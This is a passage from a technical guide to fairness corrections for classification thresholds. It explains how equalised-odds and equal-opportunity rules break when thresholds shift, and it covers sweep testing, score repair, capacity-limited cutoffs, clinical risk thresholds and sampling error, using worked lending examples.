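| Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | Group 1 TPR | Group 2 TPR | Gap (points) | Gap if both groups use group 1's threshold |
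|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1 | 96.7% | 100% | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 30 |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 20 | 0 |

The last row is the worst because the bank refuses all 45 people in group 1 who score 0.8 but approves the ten in group 2 with the same score, although all of them have an 80% chance of repaying. Reject-option classification with a centre of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1 has the same thresholds, so it would fail the same way if the bank moved the centre.

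The lottery in an equalised-odds rule doesn't prevent this. If the bank raises all the thresholds in the rule computed earlier for the lending example by 0.2 and keeps the lottery's probabilities the same, it refuses everyone in group 1 but still approves 23.3% of the good borrowers in group 2.

The changes in the lending example are abrupt because it has only four scores, but smooth distributions can produce gaps just as serious. Suppose scores can take any value, as log-odds can, and good borrowers' scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in group A, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 in group B. A group's TPR is then Φ((mean − threshold) / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a common threshold of 0, the TPR is 84.1% in group A and 63.1% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to −1 raises its TPR to 84.1% as well.

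| Change to both thresholds | Thresholds (A, B) | Group A TPR | Group B TPR | Distance that would equalise the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower by 1 | −1, −2 | 97.7% | 95.2% | 1.5 |
| None | 0, −1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 1 |
| Raise by 1 | 1, 0 | 50.0% | 63.1% | 0.5 |
| Raise by 2 | 2, 1 | 15.9% | 36.9% | 0 |

The last column comes from setting the two rates equal. If group A's threshold is t, group B's must be 1.5t − 1, so the gap between them is 1 − 0.5t. The gap shrinks as the bank becomes stricter, because group B's scores are more spread out and more of its good borrowers have very high scores.

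When group A's threshold is 2, the right distance is zero, since a common threshold of 2 would give both groups a TPR of 15.9%. The fixed distance of 1 therefore creates a gap of 21 percentage points, the same size as the gap it removed when group A's threshold was 0. When group A's threshold is above 2, group B would need a higher threshold than group A to equalise the TPRs, although the bank introduced the correction to help group B.

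### Identical and merely matching ROC curves

Two groups with the same ROC curve can still need different thresholds, because the curve doesn't show which threshold produces each operating point.

Suppose that, among both good borrowers and defaulters, group 2's scores are distributed like group 1's but are half as large. Halving the scores doesn't change how they rank people, so the two groups' ROC curves coincide. A threshold of 0.5 in group 1 produces the same operating point as 0.25 in group 2. If the bank then raises group 1's threshold to 0.8 and keeps the gap of 0.25 between the thresholds, group 2's threshold becomes 0.55, when it should be 0.4 to match group 1's operating point. Nobody in group 2 can score above 0.5, so the bank refuses the whole group.

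When the groups' curves only cross, the bank has far fewer choices of thresholds that satisfy equalised odds than when the curves coincide. The groups share the operating point at the crossing, and changing either group's threshold moves that group away from it. Without a lottery, the only other thresholds that satisfy equalised odds are at another crossing or at the ends of the curves.

The safest case is one in which the scores themselves have identical distributions in both groups, among people with the positive outcome and among people with the negative one. One common threshold then gives equalised odds wherever the bank sets it. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, also derive a limit on the gap when the distributions are only similar. Let ε₁ be the largest difference in height between the two groups' score curves (their probability densities) for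 people with the positive outcome, and ε₀ the same for people with the negative outcome. At a common threshold t,

average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap ≤ ½ × (ε₀ + ε₁) × min(t, 1 − t)

The limit on the gap is highest at a threshold of 0.5 and falls to zero at each end of the scale, where everyone gets the same decision. A small gap at an extreme threshold is therefore weak evidence that a score treats the groups alike.

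### Measured gaps across thresholds

Chen and Wu measured how much the gaps between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data vary as the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.7. They compared an ordinary model with models that earlier researchers had designed to meet a fairness criterion. The range in the table is the difference between the largest and smallest gap over those thresholds. For equalised odds, the gap is the average of the TPR and FPR gaps.

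| Criterion | Model | Accuracy | Gap at the default threshold (points) | Range of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Ordinary | 68.4% | 18.8 | 12.3 |
| Equalised odds | Trained to meet the criterion | 63.2% | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| Demographic parity | Ordinary | 68.4% | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| Demographic parity | Trained to meet the criterion | 57.4% | 6.0 | 7.9 |

Training for equalised odds reduced the gap at the default threshold by about a third but made it vary more as the threshold changed. Chen and Wu write that the constraints reduced this variation, which is true of demographic parity but contradicts their figures for equalised odds. A fairness constraint can thus make a gap more or less sensitive to the threshold. These models met the constraint through training, so the figures don't show how much the gap would change with the threshold under a post-processing rule.

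Arévalo and Oliva come closer to testing one of the classic methods. In the tests described earlier, they also moved the threshold through 25 values from 0.01 to 0.99 and compared the original scores with calibrated scores produced by Pleiss and colleagues' method. The calibrated scores had smaller gaps in approval rates at some thresholds, but were less stable and often less accurate. Arévalo and Oliva measured only these gaps, though, and the method isn't designed to equalise approval rates. They also plot the results as curves without giving the numbers.

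The more recent *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) is useful mainly as a warning about extreme thresholds. It presents a training method that reduces gaps in true positive rates, and tests it at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On COMPAS, the method reduced the average gap, adjusted for sampling error, by 13.1 points at a threshold of 0.4, 8.4 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9, but made no difference at 0.1. At thresholds of 0.3 and below, the method's models gave nearly everyone the same decision, which left accuracy at only 50% and by itself makes the gap very small. The researchers also retrained the model for every threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how a fixed rule behaves when the threshold moves.

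A small change in threshold can affect whether a test finds a significant difference between groups. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace, another face-recognition program that police use. According to ID Tech Wire, there was no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely to be false positives. At 0.64 there were no false positives. That result shows that such errors are rare at this setting, but it can't show that they are equally rare in every group, so it doesn't support the article's conclusion that the setting completely eliminates the possibility of bias.

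None of these studies keeps a classic rule unchanged, moves the threshold and measures the error rate that the rule is meant to equalise. The calculations above prove that large gaps can return, but they don't show how large the gaps usually are with real data. An organisation that expects its threshold to move has to measure these gaps for its own rule.

### The sweep test

A sweep test keeps the correction fixed, moves the threshold through the values someone might use, and records the gap between groups at each one. It needs held-out data with scores, group labels and outcomes.

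1. **Write down what moves.** For the flip probabilities, this is the software's own threshold. For group thresholds, it may be both by the same amount, and for reject-option classification it is the centre of the critical region. The test should copy what staff will actually do.
2. **Choose the range.** Costs and capacity determine it. A bank that earns $300 on a good loan and expects to lose between $300 and $900 on a default needs thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75. If several lenders use the score, the range has to cover all of them.
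3. **Choose the thresholds.** The most thorough choice is one threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores in the range. If there are too many, values that change the approval rate by equal steps are better than evenly spaced scores, because scores can bunch together.
4. **Calculate the rates.** At each threshold, record the TPR, FPR and approval rate of every group, with and without the correction. For a lottery, use the probabilities instead of a single draw, which would add noise.
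5. **Plot the results.** Put the threshold on the horizontal axis and draw a line for each group's rate. Below it, plot the gap with its sign and a confidence band, and mark the threshold for which the bank computed the rule.

The sign of the gap shows whether a different group is now worse off, as in the last row of the lending table. The separate lines show whether a small gap means equal treatment or only that nearly everyone gets the same decision. For equalised odds, the TPR and FPR gaps need separate plots, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an average.

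A correction can change how many people are approved, so comparisons of accuracy need to account for this. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that a threshold method for equalised odds reduced accuracy in the worst-served group by 13.3 points, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2. The method had chosen its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while the competing models used their default thresholds, so much of the apparent loss came from this difference in how thresholds were set. Comparing rules that approve the same number of people avoids some of this confusion.

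### Average gap and worst gap

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues summarise a whole sweep with one number, the average size of the gap when every threshold from 0 to 1 has equal weight:

average gap = average over t of |TPR₁(t) − TPR₂(t)|

The same formula works for false positive rates and approval rates. The vertical bars are important because they remove the sign, which stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. Without them, the method of Pleiss and colleagues can make the average exactly zero while gaps remain. In the example where the bank withheld a quarter of the second group's scores, the correction made the signed average zero for true positive rates but increased the average size of the gap from 10 points to 15.

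Weighting all thresholds equally also includes thresholds that nobody would use. De Vos and colleagues propose measuring gaps only over the range of thresholds that might be used. They apply the idea to approval rates, but it works just as well for error rates. The next table applies it to the lending example, using the rule that keeps group 2's threshold 0.2 below group 1's. The thresholds in the headings are group 1's.

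| Rule | Average gap, 0 to 1 | Worst gap, 0 to 1 | Average gap, 0.4 to 0.8 | Worst gap, 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 17.3 points | 40 points | 35 points | 40 points |
| Fixed distance of 0.2 | 6.7 points | 20 points | 5 points | 10 points |

Averaging over the whole scale makes the common threshold look half as unfair as it is in the range that matters. It makes the fixed distance look more unfair than it is in that range, because the 20-point gap occurs only at thresholds of 0.8 and above.

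The worst gap is usually a better basis for a decision than the average gap. Suppose the bank uses thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 for eleven months and 0.7 and 0.5 for one. The average gap over the year is less than one point, but everyone who applies in that one month faces a gap of 10 points. The same problem arises when many lenders share a score, because a small gap at other lenders doesn't help someone whose own lender has a large one. The average is more useful for comparing two rules that both have an acceptable worst gap.

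### What counts as failure

The bank should set the largest gap it will accept before it sees the results. With a limit of five points, the flip probabilities fail at the stricter threshold because of the FPR gap of 5.6 points, even though they remove most of the original gap. The fixed distance in the lending example fails at 0.7. Two other results should count as failures whatever the limit:

- The gap is larger with the correction than without it at the same threshold, as when the bank raised both thresholds by 2 in the example with normal distributions.
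- The rule gives nobody in one group a yes while approving people with the same score, or a lower one, in the other.

Sampling error makes the result less certain. Arévalo and Oliva repeatedly tested equalised-odds rules without moving the threshold. With logistic regression, the average of the TPR and FPR gaps was close to zero over all the runs, but its standard deviation between runs was 1.9 points on the Adult income data, 5.0 on COMPAS and 9.3 on the small German credit dataset. A gap of five points in a single COMPAS test could therefore easily be chance. Looking for the worst of many gaps makes a false alarm even more likely. The bank can allow for this by resampling its test cases many times, repeating the whole sweep on each sample and recording the worst gap.

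Too little data can also hide a real gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports an experiment with artificial data in which small groups had a TPR 15 points below that of a very large one. A standard significance test detected the difference in about 9% of cases when the small group had five people with the positive outcome, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group with too little evidence as unresolved. If the confidence band for a gap in a sweep test includes both zero and the bank's limit, the result is neither a pass nor a failure, and the bank needs more data before it relies on the rule at that threshold.

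## What to do when the threshold will vary

A bank that moves its threshold can undo a correction it computed for the old one. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, found this with several standard methods from AIF360. On the Adult income data, the gap in approval rates varied widely as the share of people approved changed.

A bank that expects its threshold to change can recompute the rule for each setting, or repair the scores once so that a common threshold treats the groups alike. It can also bring the groups' ROC curves closer together, or aim for equal rates only at the thresholds it will use. All four methods need information about group membership at some stage, so the legal limits described earlier apply.

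### A separate rule for each operating point

Under equal opportunity, each threshold for group 1 is paired with the threshold for group 2 that gives the same TPR. A bank can work out these pairs from past cases and look up the right one whenever its budget or costs change. In the earlier example with normal distributions, a threshold of t for group 1 was paired with 1.5t − 1 for group 2. A bank with a fixed number of loans to make moves down the list of pairs until total approvals across the two groups reach that number.

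The table does this for the lending example, using lotteries where four scores are too few. The last column shows how many borrowers would repay, on average, if the bank made the same number of loans without equalising anything.

| Common TPR | Loans, group 1 | Loans, group 2 | Total loans | Repaid | Repaid with no fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 30 | 67.5 | 50 | 51.5 |
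| 60% | 45 | 40 | 85 | 60 | 62 |
| 80% | 65 | 60 | 125 | 80 | 80 |

If the bank can fund only 75 loans, the common TPR is 54.3%, with about 41 loans going to group 1 and 34 to group 2. Keeping the thresholds 0.2 apart would have left a 10-point gap in TPR. Recomputing the rule closes that gap and reduces the number of repaid loans by fewer than two. At 25 loans there is no reduction, because every borrower scores 0.8 with or without the rule.

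Even when applications arrive one at a time and the budget keeps changing, the bank can approximate parity by preparing pairs of group thresholds in advance. De Vos and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in arguing that group thresholds can't deliver parity under these conditions. The bank does lose the exact match it would get by ranking a whole batch of applicants together.

Applicants can reasonably expect that loosening the setting will never turn their approval into a refusal. Equal opportunity meets this expectation, because raising the common TPR lowers both thresholds. If the rule uses a lottery, the bank has to give each applicant one random number and reuse it when the setting changes, so that a higher chance of approval can only turn a refusal into an approval.

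Varying the threshold is harder under equalised odds, because the bank needs a new lottery at each point on the shared curve described earlier, and loosening the rule can lower an applicant's chance of a loan. At an FPR of 10% in the lending example, the shared TPR is 26.7%, but group 2's own hull reaches 35%. Fairlearn's method would bring group 2 down by replacing a third of its decisions with random draws that each give a 10% chance of a loan. A group 2 applicant who scores 0.2 then has a 3.3% chance. If the bank loosens the rule to an FPR of 20%, group 2 is back on its own hull and the same applicant has no chance.

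The bank can avoid this with a different lottery, in which the stricter setting applies the 20% rule to a random half of group 2 and refuses the other half. This also gives an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 26.7%, and nobody's chance falls when the rule loosens. But the best applicants in group 2, who score 0.8, have only a 50% chance at the stricter setting, compared with 70% under Fairlearn's method. A bank that recomputes equalised-odds rules should compare the chances at each score from one setting to the next, because equal group rates do not show whether anyone's chance falls as the rule loosens.

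A similar problem arises when an organisation changes how large a gap it tolerates between groups. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) tracks the best group thresholds as the permitted gap grows, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. In most cases the thresholds did not move steadily in one direction, so someone could lose a favourable decision and then regain it as the permitted gap grew.

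### Group cutoffs when places are limited

Many programmes can help only a fixed number of people, which makes the threshold depend on how many places there are. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested group cutoffs in four such settings:

- mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
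- safety inspections of apartment buildings and other shared housing in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their funding goals on the website DonorsChoose

The positive outcome here is the problem that the programme wants to prevent or find, and a "yes" is a place on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues built each list in three steps:

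1. In past data, rank the members of each group by score. Next to each person, note the share of the group's positive cases found by that point in the ranking.
2. Merge the groups' rankings in order of that share and take the first k people, where k is the number of places.
3. Count how many of them come from each group, and select that many top scorers from each group in the next intake.

The merged ranking brings the groups' true positive rates as close together as possible for any k. Step 3 carries over numbers of people instead of thresholds, so the programme fills exactly k places even if scores have drifted. Goethals and colleagues use a similar method that transfers each group's share of the places.

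Without the correction, the models had large TPR gaps between groups in every setting. In the jail programme, the TPR for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people, depending on the year. The cutoffs brought the ratio close to one. The share of selected people who had the positive outcome changed by at most one percentage point in all four settings, and the differences were not statistically significant. Varying k in the jail programme gave the same result. The correction worked less consistently for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of each intake.

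Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists allow fairness to be improved with little loss of accuracy. Near the top of a ranking, positive cases are common on both sides of the cutoff, so a small shift in the cutoff is enough to close the gap. They did not test this explanation, and they expected accuracy to fall more with longer lists.

Goethals and colleagues agree only in part. They computed group thresholds for every selection rate from 1% to 100% on six datasets and measured how much the share of correct selections fell. Averaged over all selection rates, the drop was between 0 and 1.4 percentage points under equal opportunity and between 0.1 and 6.9 under demographic parity. But in four of the six datasets, the drop was largest when few people were selected. They found it negligible for very short lists only if the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model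 was good enough. In that case both groups have more than enough strong candidates, as with the 25 loans above. A programme should therefore measure the drop at its own capacity instead of relying on an average.

They also found that equal opportunity causes a greater loss when the model predicts poorly for one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that under strict capacity this loss has no upper limit. Suppose a programme has 100 places for two groups of 1,000, and 100 people in each group need one. The score identifies them perfectly in group A but gives everyone in group B the same 10% chance. Choosing only from group A would reach 100 people in need. Equal opportunity gives about 9 places to group A and 91 to group B, because most places in group B go to people who don't need them, and the programme reaches only 18 people in need. If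 1% of each group needed help and there were 10 places, equal opportunity would reduce the expected number reached from 10 to 0.2.

In the first case, demographic parity would give each group 50 places and reach 55 people in need. Equal opportunity can therefore be stricter and more wasteful than demographic parity, which reverses the usual ranking.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a milder version of equal opportunity. For each group, it counts only the positive cases that the programme could reach if that group received every place. In the example, this is 100 people in group A and 10 in group B. Equalising the share of these people that the programme reaches gives each group 50 places and again reaches 55 people. With two groups, the milder rule always reaches at least half as many people as the most efficient one, because the first half of a ranked list contains at least half of the positive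 cases in the whole list. However, the ordinary true positive rates stay unequal, at 50% and 5%, and the comparison leaves out the people in group B whom the score can't identify.

### One threshold with a limit on places

Organisations that are not allowed to use different cutoffs for different groups have fewer choices. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, keep one threshold for everyone. They find the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the TPR gap. If that threshold would select more people than there are places, they raise it until everyone selected has a place.

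With places for 25% of people, the limit on places alone determined the threshold in 80.8% of the 9,000 configurations tested. In those configurations, the weight on fairness had no effect. This table gives averages across the datasets, models and weights.

| Places, as a share of people | Limit determines the threshold | TPR | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.7% | 25.5% | 14.2 |
| 25% | 80.8% | 42.5% | 12.7 |
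| 40% | 42.1% | 68.2% | 10.8 |

When the fairness weight affects the final threshold, that threshold is higher than the one that would fill every place, so some places stay empty. On COMPAS, increasing the weight from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average TPR gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points, but also lowered the TPR from 32.5% to 26.2%. Goethals and colleagues describe deliberately leaving resources unused as a form of levelling down.

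Singh and colleagues report that standard fairness rules become almost useless under tight limits. Their equalised-odds rule filled 25% of the places and found 24% to 26% of positive cases, no better than a lottery. Their comparison left out group cutoffs like those of Rodolfa and colleagues, which stay within the same limit and lost almost nothing. The single threshold's advantage is legal, and most of the gap will probably remain if an organisation adopts it.

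### Repairing the scores

Group cutoffs require whoever sets the threshold to know about the correction. A credit agency that sells one score to many lenders can't rely on that, so it may prefer to build the correction into the score. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use the term distributional parity for a score whose average gap, taken over all thresholds, is zero. To get closer to it, they use a technique called geometric repair:

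1. Find each person's position in the ranking of their own group, for example the top fifth.
2. Look up the score at that position in each group, and average these scores with weights equal to the groups' shares of the population. The result is the fully repaired score.
3. Move each original score part of the way towards the fully repaired one. The fraction λ runs from 0, for no repair, to 1, for full repair.
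4. Choose the λ that gives the smallest average gap in the rate to be equalised.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the quantile map. If F is the share of a group with a lower score and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a score, then a member of group A with the score s gets

repaired score = (1 − λ) × s + λ × [wA × s + wB × FB⁻¹(FA(s))]

where wA and wB are the groups' population shares. The map itself needs only scores and group labels. Step 4 also needs outcomes if the bank wants to equalise error rates.

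Suppose groups A and B each have five people. The three highest scorers in group A and the two highest in group B would repay a loan.

| Position | Group A | Group B | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, A | Half repair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
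| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

After full repair, the two people at each position have the same score, so any common threshold approves equal numbers from each group and satisfies demographic parity exactly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite proofs that no other score with demographic parity at every threshold is closer, on average, to the original. Partial repair reduces the average gap in approval rates in proportion to λ, here from 22 points to 11 at λ = 0.5.

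True positive rates (TPRs) depend on where the good borrowers are in the ranking, which the map does not take into account. With the original scores, all three good borrowers in group A and one of the two in group B pass a threshold of 0.65. After full repair, two of the three in group A and both in group B pass, so the gap now favours group B. Averaged over all thresholds, the TPR gap is 15 points with no repair, 6.7 with half repair and 8.3 with full repair. Half repair is best in this example, but no value of λ removes the gap.

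Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that the average gap is a convex function of λ. As λ increases, the gap can fall and then rise, but it can't fall again after that, so a simple search finds the best value. They tested the method on two versions of the census income task, using logistic regression for race and a support vector machine for sex. The table gives gaps in percentage points. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the positive outcome scores higher than one without it.

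| Groups and rate | Average gap | Worst gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, TPR | 21.9 → 2.5 | 43.0 → 6.8 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Race, "equalised odds" | 14.2 → 2.1 | 29.9 → 5.5 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Sex, TPR | 6.5 → 1.4 | 11.4 → 4.2 | 0.884 → 0.882 |
| Sex, "equalised odds" | 3.5 → 3.2 | 7.7 → 7.9 | 0.884 → 0.882 |

The results for race are impressive, and the loss in AUC is small. Choosing λ helped, since an earlier method equivalent to full repair left a worst TPR gap of 12.9 points. The last row is close to a failure, because the average gap hardly changed and the worst gap did not fall.

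The rows for equalised odds also need care because the researchers added each group's false negative rate to its false positive rate and compared the sums. A group with both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate can have nearly the same sum as the other group. In the lending example at a threshold of 0.5, the sums are 62.5% and 66.7%, a gap of about 4 points, although the true positive rates differ by 30 points and the false positive rates by 26. A bank that uses the method for equalised odds should instead add up the sizes of these two gaps, a measure the convexity proof also covers.

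Geometric repair also can't change either group's ROC curve, because it keeps the ranking of people within each group. Equalised odds at every threshold requires the two curves to coincide. If they don't, no repair that preserves the rankings can achieve it.

Equal opportunity does not face this obstacle, and a different map can achieve it at every threshold. The merged ranking that Rodolfa and colleagues used already contains such a map. If a bank scores each person by the share of their group's good borrowers who rank above them, any common threshold on the new score equalises the true positive rates, apart from ties and sampling error. Each threshold on the new score corresponds to a pair of group thresholds on the original one. Computing the new score requires reliable outcomes for each group, and the result no longer resembles a probability. Geometric repair stays closer to the original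 scores and needs outcomes only to choose λ.

### Bringing the ROC curves together

Vummintala and colleagues change the curves themselves. Their method, FROC, takes the two groups' operating points at each common threshold and aims to keep them close together:

FPR gap + TPR gap ≤ ε

The user chooses ε. Since post-processing can lower a group's curve but not raise it, the method leaves the lower curve alone and moves the higher one towards it:

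1. Calculate both groups' operating points at k evenly spaced thresholds, and join each group's points with straight lines.
2. Around each point on the lower curve, draw the diamond formed by all points whose two gaps add up to exactly ε.
3. If the higher curve crosses the diamond, move the higher group's point along its own curve to the nearer crossing. This needs no deliberate errors.
4. If the higher curve passes above the diamond, move the point to the diamond's top corner, where the false positive rates match, or to its left corner, where the true positive rates match. Choose the corner that loses less area under the curve.
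5. Reach the new point by a lottery between the model's decision, a yes for everyone and a no for everyone.

Suppose that at one threshold the lower group has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 50%, while the higher group has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 70%. With ε at 0.1, the top corner is at an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 60%. The bank can move the higher group there by ignoring the model for a fifth of that group and approving 20% of those people at random. The adjustment only worsens decisions for the group that the model predicts better, so the objection about levelling down applies in full.

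Vummintala and colleagues prove that the result loses as little area as possible if two conditions hold. The higher curve may cross any diamond at most twice, and each of its points must have an FPR between those of the neighbouring points on the lower curve. Sampling more thresholds makes the straight lines more accurate but also brings neighbouring points closer together, so the second condition comes close to requiring equal FPRs at every common threshold. Groups with different score distributions often won't meet it.

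The method also assumes that one curve lies above the other, and Vummintala and colleagues leave crossing curves to future work. They report that the curves they examined crossed, if at all, only where the FPR was at most 20% or the TPR at least 50%, and say that practitioners typically don't work in those areas. That is doubtful, because a cautious lender wants a low FPR and a screening programme wants a high TPR. In the lending example, the most profitable equalised-odds rule was at the point where the groups' hulls cross. Where the curve assumed to be higher passes below a diamond, the algorithm leaves that curve's point unchanged, and the gap there can exceed ε.

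Where the assumptions roughly hold, the loss of accuracy can be small. For men and women in the Adult data, the largest difference between the curves was 0.08 before the adjustment. With ε at 0.05, accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. Across their experiments, Vummintala and colleagues report fairness improvements of 7% to 8% for a drop in accuracy of at most 2%. These are mild corrections of curves that were already close, so they give little indication of how much accuracy would be lost in closing a large gap.

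### Equal rates only where the threshold will be

A correction can also target only the thresholds that might be used, as the gap measurements described earlier do. De Vos and colleagues argue that enforcing parity at other thresholds can make predictions worse in order to correct decisions that no one will make. For example, a company with the budget to offer discounts to only a tenth of its customers gains nothing from parity among the rest.

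Their range runs from a chosen value τ up to 1, and one of their measures is the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions within it:

∫ from τ to 1 of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of groups 0 and 1 that score x or less, so the difference between them at any threshold is the gap in approval rates. Setting τ to 0 restores parity at every threshold.

Their own method works during training, so it isn't post-processing, and it covers only demographic parity. They first train an ordinary model and find the share of people who score above τ. They then retrain with a penalty on the distance between the two groups' scores, counting only that top share of each group.

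They compared this with a penalty on the whole distribution, using two customer-churn datasets and the Adult income dataset. For each approach, they trained models with 20 different penalty weights and plotted fairness against predictive quality, measuring both only above τ. The narrower penalty gave better trade-offs on all three datasets. Its advantage grew when the range was narrower and when they added more bias to one of the datasets by changing outcomes in one group. With little added bias, the two approaches performed about equally.

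The comparison somewhat favours the narrower method, because it scores both methods only on the range that the narrower one targets. That is the right test for an organisation that will keep its threshold within that range. The narrower method doesn't protect people affected by a threshold below τ, so the organisation has to be sure it won't need one before it gives up parity there.

A bank can apply the same idea to geometric repair without retraining. In the example with five people per group, half repair was best across all thresholds, but full repair is best if the bank will use only thresholds of 0.7 and above. Over that range, the average TPR gap is 33.3 points with no repair, 13.9 with half repair and 5.6 with full repair. The proof that the gap has no separate dips as λ changes applies to the average over all thresholds, so a bank that averages over only some of them should try a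 range of values for λ instead of relying on a quick search.

### When a guideline sets the threshold as a risk

Repaired scores cause problems when the threshold stands for a real quantity, such as a level of risk. Clinical guidelines often recommend treatment for patients whose risk exceeds a stated level. Full or partial repair changes a patient's score without changing their risk, for the same reasons that calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

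Suppose a guideline recommends a preventive drug to people with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A clinic has equal numbers of men and women, and its original scores are calibrated. Full repair averages the scores of men and women who have the same rank within their own group.

| Woman's risk | Man's risk | Repaired score | Effect at a threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
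| 8% | 14% | 11% | Both get the drug, although the woman's risk is below the guideline |
| 5% | 12% | 8.5% | Neither gets it, although the man's risk is above the guideline |

Doctors can weigh these errors by net benefit, which is the share of patients a rule treats correctly minus t/(1 − t) times the share it treats unnecessarily, where t is the guideline's threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one correct treatment. Treating 1,000 women with an 8% risk reduces net benefit by the equivalent of about 22 correctly treated patients, and so does failing to treat 1,000 men with a 12% risk. The repair equalises treatment rates but makes both groups worse off by the guideline's standard.

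No single adjusted threshold would suit the repaired scores, because a repaired score of 11% means an 8% risk for a woman and a 14% risk for a man. The clinic would need a different threshold for each sex, which defeats the purpose of a score meant to work with one threshold for everyone.

Unequal error rates can still be a sign that the original score is wrong. The 2026 review *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* describes a study of 109,490 patients in which models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had lower true positive rates for women and tended to underestimate their risk. If women with a score of 8% have an actual risk of 10%, the remedy is to recalibrate their scores, which brings treatment into line with the guideline and reduces the gap in true positive rates. Geometric repair might also raise women's scores, but the amount would depend on men's scores rather than women's actual risk.

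Direct tests of repaired cardiovascular scores seem to be scarce, but related work supports the same conclusion. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a 2022 comparison of fairness methods in healthcare, in which Pfohl and colleagues found that adding fairness to the training objective typically did not increase net benefit. They recommended training an ordinary model and then setting the thresholds carefully.

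A clinic may be unable to treat everyone above the guideline's threshold, and then it has to raise the threshold above the ideal one. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing the net benefit in each group and paying particular attention to the group with the least. The clinic can raise the threshold less for the most underserved group. This usually lowers the total net benefit, and plotting the possible combinations shows how much the clinic gives up for each improvement in the worst-off group. The scores keep their meaning, so a doctor can still tell a patient their risk.

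### Choosing between the options

The best approach depends largely on who controls the threshold. A bank that sets its own can change its group cutoffs whenever it changes the threshold. This is usually the most accurate option because each set of cutoffs only has to suit one threshold. A credit agency doesn't control lenders' thresholds, so it has to build the correction into the score before lenders receive it.

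| Situation | Suitable option | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation fills a known number of places and may use group membership | Recompute the group cutoffs for each list | Equal opportunity can waste most of the places if the score is poor for one group |
| Many users apply their own thresholds and want equal approval rates | Full geometric repair | The scores no longer show each person's risk |
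| Many users apply their own thresholds and want equal true positive rates | A score built from each group's TPR, or partial geometric repair if outcomes are scarce | The new score isn't a probability, and partial repair leaves a gap |
| Both error rates must be close at every threshold | FROC, if one group's curve lies above the other's and they are already close | Random errors for the better-predicted group |
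| The threshold will stay within a known range | Repair chosen for that range, or retraining with a penalty limited to it | No protection outside the range |
| A guideline states the threshold as a risk | Calibrated scores with the guideline's threshold | Error rates can remain unequal |
| The law forbids using group membership in decisions | One threshold, with the gap reported at each setting | Most of the gap remains |

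## Checking the rule on new data and against retraining

A correction can fail even if the bank never moves its threshold. The bank equalised the rates in a sample of past cases, and new applicants may differ from that sample by chance or because the population has changed. A retrained model might also have closed the same gap with fewer errors.

### Sampling error

In the lending example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 gave both groups a TPR of exactly 80%. That match rests on only 60 good borrowers in group 1 and 40 in group 2. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with the positive outcome, then

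standard error of the TPR gap = √[TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂)/n₂]

This gives a standard error of 8.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to 16 points.

At a TPR of 80%, the standard error of a single group's rate is 4 points with 100 positive cases and 1.3 points with 1,000. The gap between two groups is less certain than either rate:

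| Positive cases in the two groups | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 5.7 points | ±11.1 points |
| 100 and 1,000 | 4.2 points | ±8.2 points |
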